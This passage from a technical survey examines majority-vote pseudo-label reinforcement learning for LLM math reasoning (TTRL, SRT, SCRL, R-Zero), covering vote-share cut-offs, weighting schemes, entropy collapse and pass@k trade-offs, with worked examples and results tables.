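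At each step, Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 samples for each of 16 questions and used all 32 for both voting and training. Reinforcement learning with an answer key typically needs 16 to 64 samples per question anyway, so voting required no extra samples. They left samples without a readable answer out of the vote and skipped a question only if none of its samples had one, so questions with split votes stayed in training.

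SRT works with any of the usual algorithms. Shafayat and colleagues chose RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples and does not divide by the standard deviation. When five of eight samples agree, each agreeing sample has an advantage of 1 − 4/7, or +0.43, and each of the others has 0 − 5/7, or −0.71. Unanimous votes again produce no update. RLOO differs most from GRPO when votes are nearly unanimous. The average size of the advantage in a seven-to-one vote is 44% of that in a four-to-four vote under RLOO, compared with 66% under GRPO, so RLOO concentrates learning even more on split votes.

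When trained on MATH or AIME, SRT matched the best accuracy of training with true answers, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. On all three training sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double that of the original model. On DAPO, the hardest set, it reached only about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with true answers. Its accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. Results were much the same for a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which was stable on MATH, mixed on AIME and declined late in training on DAPO.

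When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, as in TTRL, they compared the trained model's majority vote over 32 samples with the original model's, which is a tougher baseline than single responses. The gains were modest, and larger on the bigger test sets. On AIME 2024, the majority reward soon approached its maximum and accuracy levelled off. They suggested that the model had settled on one answer per problem and no longer received useful updates, as expected when unanimous votes give zero advantages.

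Researchers have since extended the approach beyond text. MM-UPT, one of the successors listed in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), applies a majority reward to reasoning about images.

### How much of the gain is better reasoning

An automatic grader marks a response as wrong if it can't extract the answer, even when the reasoning is sound. Training can therefore raise a score just by teaching the model to put its answers in a format the grader can read.

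Hübotter and colleagues ran TTRL on three Qwen3 models and confirmed large gains in mathematics and small ones in science. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, rose from 21.7% to 42.5% on AIME 2024 and from 23.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025, but only from 49.1% to 51.1% on GPQA. Qwen3-8B-Base did not improve on GPQA. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because Hübotter and colleagues reported the best score reached during training.

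On MATH-500, their measurements show how much a gain depends on the starting score. Qwen3-8B scored 69.6% before training and 85.4% after, a gain of almost 16 points. Zuo and colleagues, testing the same model with different prompts and length limits, had measured a rise from 82.3% to 89.3%, or 7 points. The two sets of scores differ by almost 13 points before training and about 4 points after.

Hübotter and colleagues also calculated the minimum part of a gain that comes from better reasoning. They assumed that responses with an unreadable answer are no more likely to contain correct reasoning than readable ones. Dividing the original model's accuracy by the fraction of its responses that were readable then gives the highest accuracy its reasoning could have supported. Any accuracy above that after training comes from better reasoning. They applied this to their own method, which trains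 on related questions with true answers. For Qwen3-8B, at least 21.0 of the 29.2 points gained on AIME 2024 came from better reasoning, but on MATH-500 the minimum was only 6.0 of 15.6 points.

Another doubt is that TTRL's largest gains and SRT's main results come from Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that training with little or no supervision produces large improvements on MATH-500, AMC and AIME mainly in this family, and seldom in models such as Llama. It attributes this to data contamination, meaning that the models' original training data included test problems. A model that has partly memorized the answers could recover them through voting without learning to reason any better. Contamination can't explain all of TTRL's gains, because TTRL also improved Llama-3.1-8B. But that model gained 15 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 37 from a slightly lower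 starting score.

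## How problems with split votes are dropped or down-weighted

TTRL and SRT train on the majority answer, however narrowly it wins. When the vote is split, they still label that answer correct and treat every other answer as a mistake.

Some methods give questions with split votes less influence on training. They may skip a question unless the majority answer reaches a minimum vote share, give it a weight that grows with the vote share, or restrict training to easier problems from the start. The remaining labels are usually more accurate, but the questions that lose influence tend to be the hard ones, where the model has the most to learn.

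Vote shares vary widely even within one benchmark. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 32 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on each of 83 AMC problems. Nearly all the samples agreed on some problems, while on others they were split among many different answers.

### Minimum vote shares

The same cut-off can drop a much larger share of problems from one dataset than from another. When Prasad and colleagues required half the votes, about 5,300 of 6,700 GSM8K problems passed in the first round, but only 600 MATH problems did.

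A suitable cut-off also depends on the form of the answer. The answer to a ZebraLogic puzzle is a table, and two samples rarely agree on every cell. For these puzzles, Prasad and colleagues required a majority answer to have only two votes out of 16 in the first round, and half the votes in the second.

A vote share alone doesn't show how close the runner-up came. SCRL, the method proposed in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore reinforces the majority answer only if it has a vote share of at least 0.375 and leads the second most frequent answer by more than 0.125. In both bicycle votes from the first section, the majority answer's share of 0.4 is high enough, but its lead of four votes to three is only 0.1. SCRL would not reinforce any answer to that question, although it can still penalize rare ones.

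The argument for these conditions rests on how GRPO scales rewards. If a fraction f of the samples gives the majority answer, each of those samples has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). This is 0.5 when f is 0.8 and 3 when f is 0.1, so each majority sample gets six times as much weight in the second case. If the majority answer is wrong when f is small, a few samples can strongly train the model toward it.

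SCRL holds a new vote each time a question comes up, so a question that fails one vote can return later. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on AMC, the fraction of labels that passed rose over time. The model may have been getting better at the problems, but agreement on a wrong answer can also grow.

### Weights that grow with the vote

Weighting questions avoids the sharp boundary of a cut-off, such as one at 0.5 that drops a question with a vote share of 0.49 but counts one with 0.51 in full. The 2022 fine-tuning method and Prasad and colleagues' loss both use weights, and RESTRAIN, a later method, also down-weights questions with split votes.

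SCRL gives samples with the majority answer a reward equal to that answer's vote share, instead of 1. With GRPO, this change alone would have no effect, because GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by 0.4 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.4, so the factor cancels. The vote share matters in SCRL only because the reward has other terms, which penalize rare answers and uncertain responses, and the vote share sets how much the majority answer counts relative to them. Replacing these graded rewards with fixed values of +1, 0 and −1 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 8.4% to 5.1% on AIME 2025 and from 41.5% to 39.8% on AMC.

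Wang, Wang and colleagues based their weights on a distinction between two kinds of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the vote may by chance pick a different answer. When there are only two possible answers, they bounded the probability of the second error by exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where m is the number of samples and p is the chance that one sample is right. With p = 0.6, the bound is 28% for 64 samples and 0.6% for 256.

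Their method addresses only the second error. Like Prasad and colleagues' method, it trains on pairs of winning and losing samples. Let ν be the probability, under the model being trained, that the winner of a pair ranks above the loser. Each pair gets a weight proportional to ν^(1/β), and its effect on the model is also proportional to 1 − ν. When the vote share is low, the method uses a smaller β, which shifts weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the labeled order. These pairs change the model little because their 1 − ν is small.

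Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν of 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, the average push is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.30. With β = 0.25, the weights become 0.91 and 0.09, and the average push falls to 0.13, so the question stays in training but moves the model less than half as far.

This method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It also includes a cache that reduces forgetting, so the weights may explain only part of the improvement. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong majority can still look highly reliable if it is decisive.

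### A worked example with 1,000 questions

An invented set of 1,000 questions shows the trade-off. The majority answer is right for 95% of the 400 questions where its vote share is at least 0.8, 70% of the 300 where its share is between 0.5 and 0.8, and 35% of the 300 where its share is below 0.5.

| Rule | Questions kept | Label accuracy | Correct labels dropped | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
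| Keep everything | 1,000 | 69.5% | 0 | 305 |
| Vote share of at least 0.5 | 700 | 84.3% | 105 | 110 |
| Vote share of at least 0.8 | 400 | 95.0% | 315 | 20 |

The cut at 0.5 looks worthwhile because it removes more wrong labels (195) than correct ones (105). Raising it to 0.8 removes another 90 wrong labels but also 210 more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong label hurts training compared with how much a correct one helps, which label accuracy doesn't measure.

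Weighting each question in proportion to its vote share falls in between. If the average shares in the three groups are 0.9, 0.65 and 0.35, correct labels carry 78% of the total weight. Every question is kept, but one in the last group counts, on average, a little more than a third as much as one in the first.

Every rule in the table keeps the 20 wrong labels with high vote shares, and weighting by vote share gives them more influence than most of the correct labels. They make up 7% of the errors with no cut, 18% after the cut at 0.5, and 100% after the cut at 0.8.

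The example is also optimistic in assuming that accuracy rises steeply with vote share. Ding found that nearly half of GPT-4.1's confident majorities on GPQA were wrong, so even a high cut-off would leave only slightly more than half of the labels correct.

### What a split vote can mean

Votes can split for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Dropping a question makes sense if the question is bad or nobody can tell which answer is right.

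A vote may split because the problem is hard. A few samples may find the right approach while the rest go wrong in different ways, as in the first bicycle vote. Dropping the problem then discards something worth learning. Or the model may be guessing and every sample may be wrong, in which case any label from the vote would be wrong too.

A vote may split because the question is faulty. The question may leave out a fact, use a word with two meanings or contradict itself, and the samples then answer different versions of it. This is especially likely when a model writes its own questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a model on questions written by a copy of itself. Huang, Yu and colleagues argue that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question, or an unreliable label. They therefore also treat a minimum vote share as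 quality control.

Votes can split because a question has several valid answers. If it asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, the samples might split evenly between 11, 13, 17 and 19, all of them correct. Forcing one answer as the label would then penalize three quarters of these correct samples, and a vote-share cut-off of 0.5 would discard a question the model answers correctly every time. The remedy is to change how the reward checks answers.

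Finally, a program may count matching answers as different. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out that voting needs a reliable way to extract and compare answers, which many tasks lack. Suppose six of ten samples calculate the same speed but round it differently, so that two give 12.3, two give 12.34 and two give 12.343, while the other four make the same mistake and give 15. A program that compares the exact text will pick 15, with a vote share of 0.4. Its lead of 0.2 over each of the other answers is large enough to meet SCRL's margin requirement.

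Samples with no readable answer cause a similar problem, because the vote share depends on whether they count in the total. If 12 of 32 samples have a readable answer and nine of those agree, the vote share is 0.75 among the readable samples but 0.28 among all 32.

On Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5% with SCRL, compared with 33.5% with plain TTRL. *What If Consensus Lies?* attributes this partly to the answers, which vary in numerical precision and can take several equivalent forms, and partly to the small model's lack of the necessary physics knowledge. According to the paper, the model's votes were fragmented as a result, and few passed the two conditions, which left too few labels for training. On the same problems, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.1% with SCRL, while with TTRL it peaked at 10.8% before its accuracy fell.

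Neither *R-Zero* nor *What If Consensus Lies?* measures how many split votes come from each cause. Vote counts alone cannot distinguish the causes, since a 4-3-2-1 split looks the same whether the question is hard, faulty or badly parsed.

### Right answers that lose the vote

A cut-off discards usable problems when the right answer is among the samples but has too few votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* does not report how often this happens, but its figures for untrained Qwen2.5-3B on AMC give a lower limit. At least one of 16 samples was right on 67.5% of the problems (56 of 83), and on average 23.2% of the samples were right. The right answer had at least half the votes on at most 38 problems, because any more would have made that average higher. On at least 18 problems, then, the model found the right answer but gave it less than half the votes.

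On those 18 or more problems, training with a cut-off at 0.5 can't teach the model the right answer. Either the right answer wins with too small a share and the cut-off removes the problem, or another answer wins. Labelling every problem with its most common answer would reward the right answer in the first case and penalize it in the second. The averages don't show how many problems fall into each case.

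Another way to measure outvoted answers is to select from the same samples by a better rule than counting. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model to do this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scores each candidate answer using five features, including its length, its votes relative to the leading answer, and how similar its supporting lines of reasoning are. With 99 samples per question, its choices were right more often than the majority answer by 3.6% on MATH-500, 6.8% on PopQA and 8.0% on HotpotQA. (The last two are sets of factual questions.)

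These are relative gains. If voting got half the questions right, a gain of 8.0% would mean four more correct answers per hundred questions. The number of outvoted right answers is at least as large as the gain, because the ranker misses some of them and sometimes rejects a right answer that had won. Marina and colleagues found that the ranker still fell far short of a perfect selector. Some of the gain on factual questions may come from right answers whose votes were divided among different wordings. The ranker learned from questions with known answers, so its success doesn't show that a model could recover these answers without an answer key.

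Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. Their method shows the model a summary of one solution for each distinct answer and has it choose the most plausible. Training on these choices raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with standard TTRL. This suggests that for many of the majority answers TTRL trained on, there was a better answer among the samples.

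### Why medium-difficulty questions teach the most

Dropping split votes has another drawback in reinforcement learning. When training uses an answer key, the model learns most from questions it gets right in about half its samples.

Let p be the chance that a sample is right. With a gold reward, right samples score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the average is p. Subtracting the average gives right samples an advantage of 1 − p and wrong ones −p. A fraction p of the samples pushes the model with strength 1 − p towards what right samples have in common, and a fraction 1 − p pushes it with strength p away from what wrong samples have in common. The expected update is therefore

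p(1 − p) × (average direction of right samples − average direction of wrong samples)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 when p is one half and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns the factor into its square root, as in Hübotter and colleagues' formula. This flattens the peak but leaves it at one half.

With a majority reward, the vote share v replaces p. The update is still largest when v is one half, but whether it pushes the model toward the correct answer now depends on whether the majority label is correct.

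In the invented set of 1,000 questions, this gives the least accurate labels more influence than the most accurate ones. With average vote shares of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.35, the factor v(1 − v) is 0.09 for the first group and about 0.23 for the other two. The 400 questions with the most reliable labels supply 21% of the training signal, and the 300 with the least reliable labels supply 40%. Correct labels make up 69.5% of all labels but supply only 61% of the signal. Dropping questions with vote shares below 0.5 raises the correct share of the signal to 79%. Dropping those below 0.8 raises it to 95% but discards four fifths of the signal.

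### R-Zero and questions near 50% agreement

R-Zero is designed to find questions on which the model's answers are split. Huang, Yu and colleagues start with two copies of one model: a Challenger that writes math questions and a Solver that answers them. They train the Challenger while the Solver stays fixed, then train the Solver on the Challenger's questions, and repeat.

To score a question, the Solver answers it ten times. If v is the vote share of the majority answer, the Challenger's reward is

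1 − 2 × |v − ½|

The Challenger's reward is 1 when five of the ten samples agree and 0 when all ten do, minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and Huang, Yu and colleagues keep those on which three to seven of the ten samples give the majority answer. The Solver trains on these questions and is rewarded for matching the majority answer.

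The filter removes questions with very high vote shares as well as those with very low ones. Of the 1,000 invented questions, it would remove all 400 with vote shares of at least 0.8 because the Solver has little left to learn from them, even though their labels are the most reliable.

Huang, Yu and colleagues justify the 50% target with the theoretical result that the distance between the current Solver and the best attainable one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the chance of a right answer and β controls how much randomness the training rewards. This lower limit is highest at p = ½, but the distance itself may peak elsewhere. R-Zero measures v, the degree of agreement, rather than p. The paper calls v the Solver's "empirical accuracy", but nobody has checked whether the answers are right.

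Over the rounds, the questions became harder and the labels less accurate. The table shows label accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base, measured against another model's answers, and the Solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.6 before training.

| Round | Label accuracy, GPT-4o as reference (%) | Label accuracy, Gemini as reference (%) | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
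| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The GPT-4o figures come from 200 questions per round, and the Gemini figures come from a separate check with a sample of 500. Both sets fall steadily, but they differ by 14 points by the third round. Huang, Yu and colleagues do not reconcile them, and either reference model could be wrong about some of the answers.

In the first round, voting worked well even though the filter had removed every near-unanimous question. The untrained model answered 48.0% of the sampled questions correctly, as judged by GPT-4o, while 79.0% of the majority labels were correct. In the third round, the Solver from the previous round answered 45.0% correctly and 63.0% of the labels were correct, so the advantage of voting fell from 31 points to 18.

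Most of the improvement also came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. But label accuracy doesn't fully explain when training stops helping. The smallest model Huang, Yu and colleagues tested (0.6 billion parameters) reached its best score after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when 48.8% of its labels were correct. They suggest that a loss of variety from training only on self-generated data may also contribute.

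Training the Challenger to aim for 50% agreement seems to help. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger averaged 45.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for the full method. Part of the gap may come from the penalty for similar questions, since removing that penalty alone lowered the score by 3.3 points in another test.

In that other test, switching off the filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4. On general reasoning benchmarks, the average fell from 31.2 to 26.7, almost back to the untrained model's 26.3. (The paper's text puts this drop at over 6 points, but its table gives 4.5.) The filter removes both easy questions and badly split ones, and the test doesn't show which removal brought the benefit.

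*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, a successor that also keeps questions of medium difficulty. R-Few gives the Challenger human-written examples and selects training questions from both human-written and generated ones.

### Training on easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained on only the easiest third of the difficult DAPO set. When they had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the full set with SRT, its accuracy had peaked and then fallen. They suspected that on hard problems a model learns to give consistent answers more easily than correct ones.

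One version chose this third by the fraction of the original model's samples that were right, which requires an answer key. The other used the majority answer's vote share, which does not. The second version works like a cut-off, except that it keeps a fixed proportion of the problems instead of every problem above a fixed vote share. It also selected problems only once, before training, so a problem it dropped never got another vote.

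With either selection, accuracy on separate test questions did not fall during three passes over the subset, which is as much training as one pass over the full set. Accuracy reached about the same level as it did with training on all of DAPO using true answers. Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base on the same subsets and again saw no decline, although they caution that accuracy could still fall with longer training.

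Training may have stayed stable partly because there was little to learn. On the easy subset, the average majority reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.9. With an average vote share of 0.9, the factor v(1 − v) can average at most 0.09, about a third of its maximum. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this weak signal is probably why the model did not learn to exploit the reward.

The experiment changed several things at once. Compared with the full set, the easy third has more accurate labels, produces weaker updates and contains fewer distinct problems, which the model sees more often. Training on a random third for three passes would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of repetition.

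SRT's result is compatible with R-Zero's. R-Zero made its largest gain in the first round and had declined by the fourth, while SRT trained stably for longer on the easy subset. Together, these results fit the view that questions with split votes speed up learning but also have more label errors. But the two methods used different models and questions, so their results can't show which vote shares are best.

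### Changing only the cut-off

Prasad and colleagues chose their cut-off of half the votes by checking accuracy on questions set aside for tuning. For reinforcement learning, *What If Consensus Lies?* compares minimum vote shares of 0.25 and 0.375 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with SCRL's other rules fixed. The table gives percent accuracy for this comparison, repeated at two values of a separate threshold, the vote share below which SCRL can penalize an answer.

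| Benchmark | Penalty threshold | Cut-off of 0.25 | Cut-off of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.0625 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.125 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| AMC | 0.0625 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| AMC | 0.125 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0625 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.125 | 85.4 | 86.2 |

The stricter cut-off helped most on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, where split votes are most common. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain of 3.8 points amounts to about one problem. The differences on MATH-500 are under a point and go in both directions. The same settings score 67.5% on AMC in this test and 68.5% in the paper's main results, so small differences mean little here.

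Removing both the minimum share and the required lead, so that SCRL reinforced every majority answer, had similar effects on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy fell from 8.4% to 3.9% on AIME 2025 and rose slightly on AMC, from 41.5% to 41.8%. In all these runs, SCRL could still learn from a question that failed the cut-off by penalizing its rare answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* also reports a run that kept the cut-off but removed these penalties, so questions with split votes contributed much less. Accuracy on AIME 2025 then fell to 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%.

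## How training on majority answers narrows a model's outputs

Cut-offs and weights change which questions a model learns from, but every update on a majority answer still moves probability towards that answer and away from the others. This effect, called sharpening, makes answers the model already tends to give more likely. He et al. showed that, under their assumptions, continued training on one question puts nearly all the probability on the answer that was most common at the start.

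### The optimal update

He and colleagues started from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. Let π(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, π_ref(y) the probability that a reference model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

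The best π has an exact formula. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

A majority reward is either 1 or 0, so if p is the probability of the majority answer under the reference model, its probability at the optimum is

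p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), regardless of the answer's share of the votes or whether it is correct.

### Three updates, worked through

Suppose β is 1 and a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The odds of the first answer are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. One full update multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, which raises them to 1.81 and the probability to 0.64. The updated model then becomes the reference for the next vote and update.

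| Full updates | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

(Nats come from using natural logarithms in the entropy formula. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

If the first answer is right, training has more than doubled the model's accuracy on this question. If the second is right, its probability has fallen from 0.35 to about 0.04, and the chance that at least one of ten samples gives it has fallen from 99% to 34%.

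### The theorem and its assumptions

He et al. proved that the probability of the majority answer tends to 1 if this process continues. Once that probability is close to 1, each full update multiplies the remaining probability by about e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 in the example.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues argue that this holds when each vote counts many samples, because the most likely answer then reliably wins and training only makes it more likely. With few samples, an answer with a probability of 0.35 can easily beat one with 0.40, and the update then favours the less likely answer.

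The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. He and colleagues measure the penalty from the current model, so each update can move as far as the one before. If it were always measured from the original model, the first answer in the example would stop at a probability of 0.64, however long training continued. In practice, the penalty is often too weak for this to help. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a coefficient of 0.001, which by the same formula would multiply the odds by e^1000 and put the stopping point at practically 1.

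Real training is slower mainly because each update covers only part of the distance to the optimum. If every update in the example covered a tenth of the distance, ten updates would take the first answer to 0.63, slightly less than one full update would. The theorem still holds for partial updates, as long as each covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance.

To check this, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The table gives the majority answer's vote share in percent.

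| Problem | Step 1 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12.7 | 48.9 | 91.1 | 99.8 |
| 187 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 79.9 | 99.0 |
| 262 | 15.1 | 51.4 | 90.1 | 99.4 |
| 122 | 11.3 | 43.6 | 84.3 | 98.5 |

All four votes were badly split at the start, and 50 training steps made them nearly unanimous without changing any of the majority answers. On problem 146, the odds of the majority answer grew by an average of 18% per step. Votes can also converge when the majority answers are mostly wrong. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, the average vote share approached 100% while almost none of the majority answers were right.

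The theorem describes one question in isolation, and Wilson and colleagues dispute that it explains ordinary training runs. Majority votes over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on 66.4% of MATH-500 questions before TTRL and on 85.2% after it, which could not happen if every question kept its first majority answer. Wilson and colleagues point out that training on any question updates the parameters used for all of them. They measured that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution to an update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch can therefore move probability towards an answer that lost the vote. Even so, Wilson and colleagues found that training with a majority reward mainly sharpened single responses, and that training with true answers ended with more accurate majority votes on new questions.

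### Different answers and different reasoning

A model can lose variety in its answers without losing variety in its reasoning. The optimal update multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by the same factor, so these responses keep their relative probabilities. In the theorem's limit, the model behaves like the original model with all other answers removed.

Suppose four equally likely lines of reasoning lead to the first answer in the example. The entropy over these four is 1.39 nats both before training and at the limit, where the answer entropy is zero. The model would then always give the same answer but reach it in as many ways as before.

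In practice, the model's reasoning usually becomes less varied too. The formula raises the probability of every reasoning path that leads to the majority answer, including paths the model did not sample. A real update uses a few dozen samples, so it reinforces common paths more often than rare ones, which widens the gap in probability between them.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) analysed the same effect token by token. The model samples likely tokens most often, so positive advantages tend to make them even likelier, and negative advantages tend to make them less likely. Jin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on true answers. Token entropy fell from about 0.37 before training to 0.015 by the end when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and rose to 0.88 when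 they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the rewarded answer is right, so it should apply to a majority reward as well.

### Token entropy with majority and gold rewards

When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO set, token entropy fell faster with the majority reward than with the gold reward.

The three-answer example suggests one reason why the majority reward narrows outputs more than a gold reward does. If the second answer is right, the gold reward first has to move probability away from the leading answer. Answer entropy then falls from 1.08 nats to 0.95 after one full update and 0.35 after three, compared with 0.89 and 0.30 under the majority reward. Another likely reason is that only the majority reward updates the model on questions it always gets wrong.

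Training with a gold reward still narrows the model's outputs considerably. In Jin and colleagues' standard run, token entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12. With four parameter updates per batch of samples instead of one, it fell to 0.02.

Token entropy is a reasonable guide to variety in wording. Jin and colleagues found that the fraction of distinct word sequences in a model's responses closely followed entropy during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Entropy is a poorer guide to accuracy, which can improve without a loss of entropy. When they added a bonus that held entropy near its original level, the model averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for the run with four updates per batch.

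Jin and colleagues also found that training made the model overconfident. It assigned higher probabilities to both its right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two sets of probabilities shrank. If the same happens with a majority reward, the model's confidence becomes less useful for detecting wrong labels as training goes on.

Some test-time methods make the loss of entropy worse. *ECHO* (2026) examines methods that use entropy to decide where a response should branch into several continuations. It reports that they often reduce entropy too quickly early in training, when the pseudo-labels are least reliable, and then overfit to those labels. Its proposed method slows the decline by limiting early updates.

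### Small and uniform training sets

A less varied training set also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues sorted the DAPO problems into 1,000 clusters of similar problems and built training sets from the largest clusters. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same sizes. The table shows token entropy at the end of training and average pass@64 (in percent) on the five mathematics benchmarks.

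| Training problems | Entropy, similar problems | Entropy, random problems | pass@64, similar problems | pass@64, random problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 69.6 | 71.8 |

Training on the full set gave an entropy of 0.118 and a pass@64 of 74.4%. The size of the set had a larger effect than the similarity of its problems, especially at 616 problems. At equal sizes, training on similar problems led to lower entropy in four of the five comparisons and lower pass@64 in all five, though some of the differences are tiny.

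The model trained on the set of 616 similar problems had the best average accuracy for a single response, 45.1% compared with 44.1% for the full set. It also had the narrowest outputs, so a developer who looked only at single responses would have preferred the narrowest model.

These runs used true answers, but the result is relevant to majority rewards because TTRL often trains on very small sets, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Filters that drop questions with split votes shrink the training set further.

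### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

If a model gets a question right with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is right (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k = 16, this is 99.97% when p is 0.4, so raising p further improves pass@1 but can hardly improve pass@16. Reducing p from 0.35 to 0.04 lowers pass@1 by 31 points and pass@16 by about 52 points.

Suppose that a test has two questions, each with the probabilities from the worked example. The first answer is right for question A and the second is right for question B. After three full updates towards the first answer, the scores in percent are:

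| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@16 before | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Question B | 35 | 4 | 100 | 48 |
| Average | 37.5 | 48.6 | 99.9 | 74.2 |

Single responses have improved on average, but the model now often fails to find an answer it used to find easily. If training continues to the theorem's limit, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so pass@16 equals pass@1.

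Zhou and colleagues observed this limit when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 with TTRL. Before training, the model solved 10.0% of the 30 problems in one attempt (pass@1) and 32.4% in sixteen (pass@16). After training, both scores were 16.7%, because the model solved five problems every time and never solved the other 25. For Qwen3-8B-Base, both scores ended at 20.0%.

They trained both models on three question sets and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives pass@1 / pass@16 in percent for the smaller model.

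| Benchmark | No training | TTRL on MATH | TTRL on MATH-500 | TTRL on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 43.6 / 65.8 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 35.1 / 73.5 |

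Across both models, TTRL raised pass@1 in 28 of 30 comparisons and lowered pass@16 in 24. Training on AIME 2024, the smallest training set, lowered pass@16 the most, as Jin and colleagues' results would suggest. GPQA differs from the other benchmarks because each question has four options, so sixteen random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A fall in pass@16 there mostly shows that the model's answers cover fewer options.

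This loss does not always occur. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, pass@16 rose on four of the five benchmarks. With the much larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, it rose from 80.8% to 86.2% on AIME 2024, but that run lasted only 30 steps, so it may have ended before much narrowing took place.

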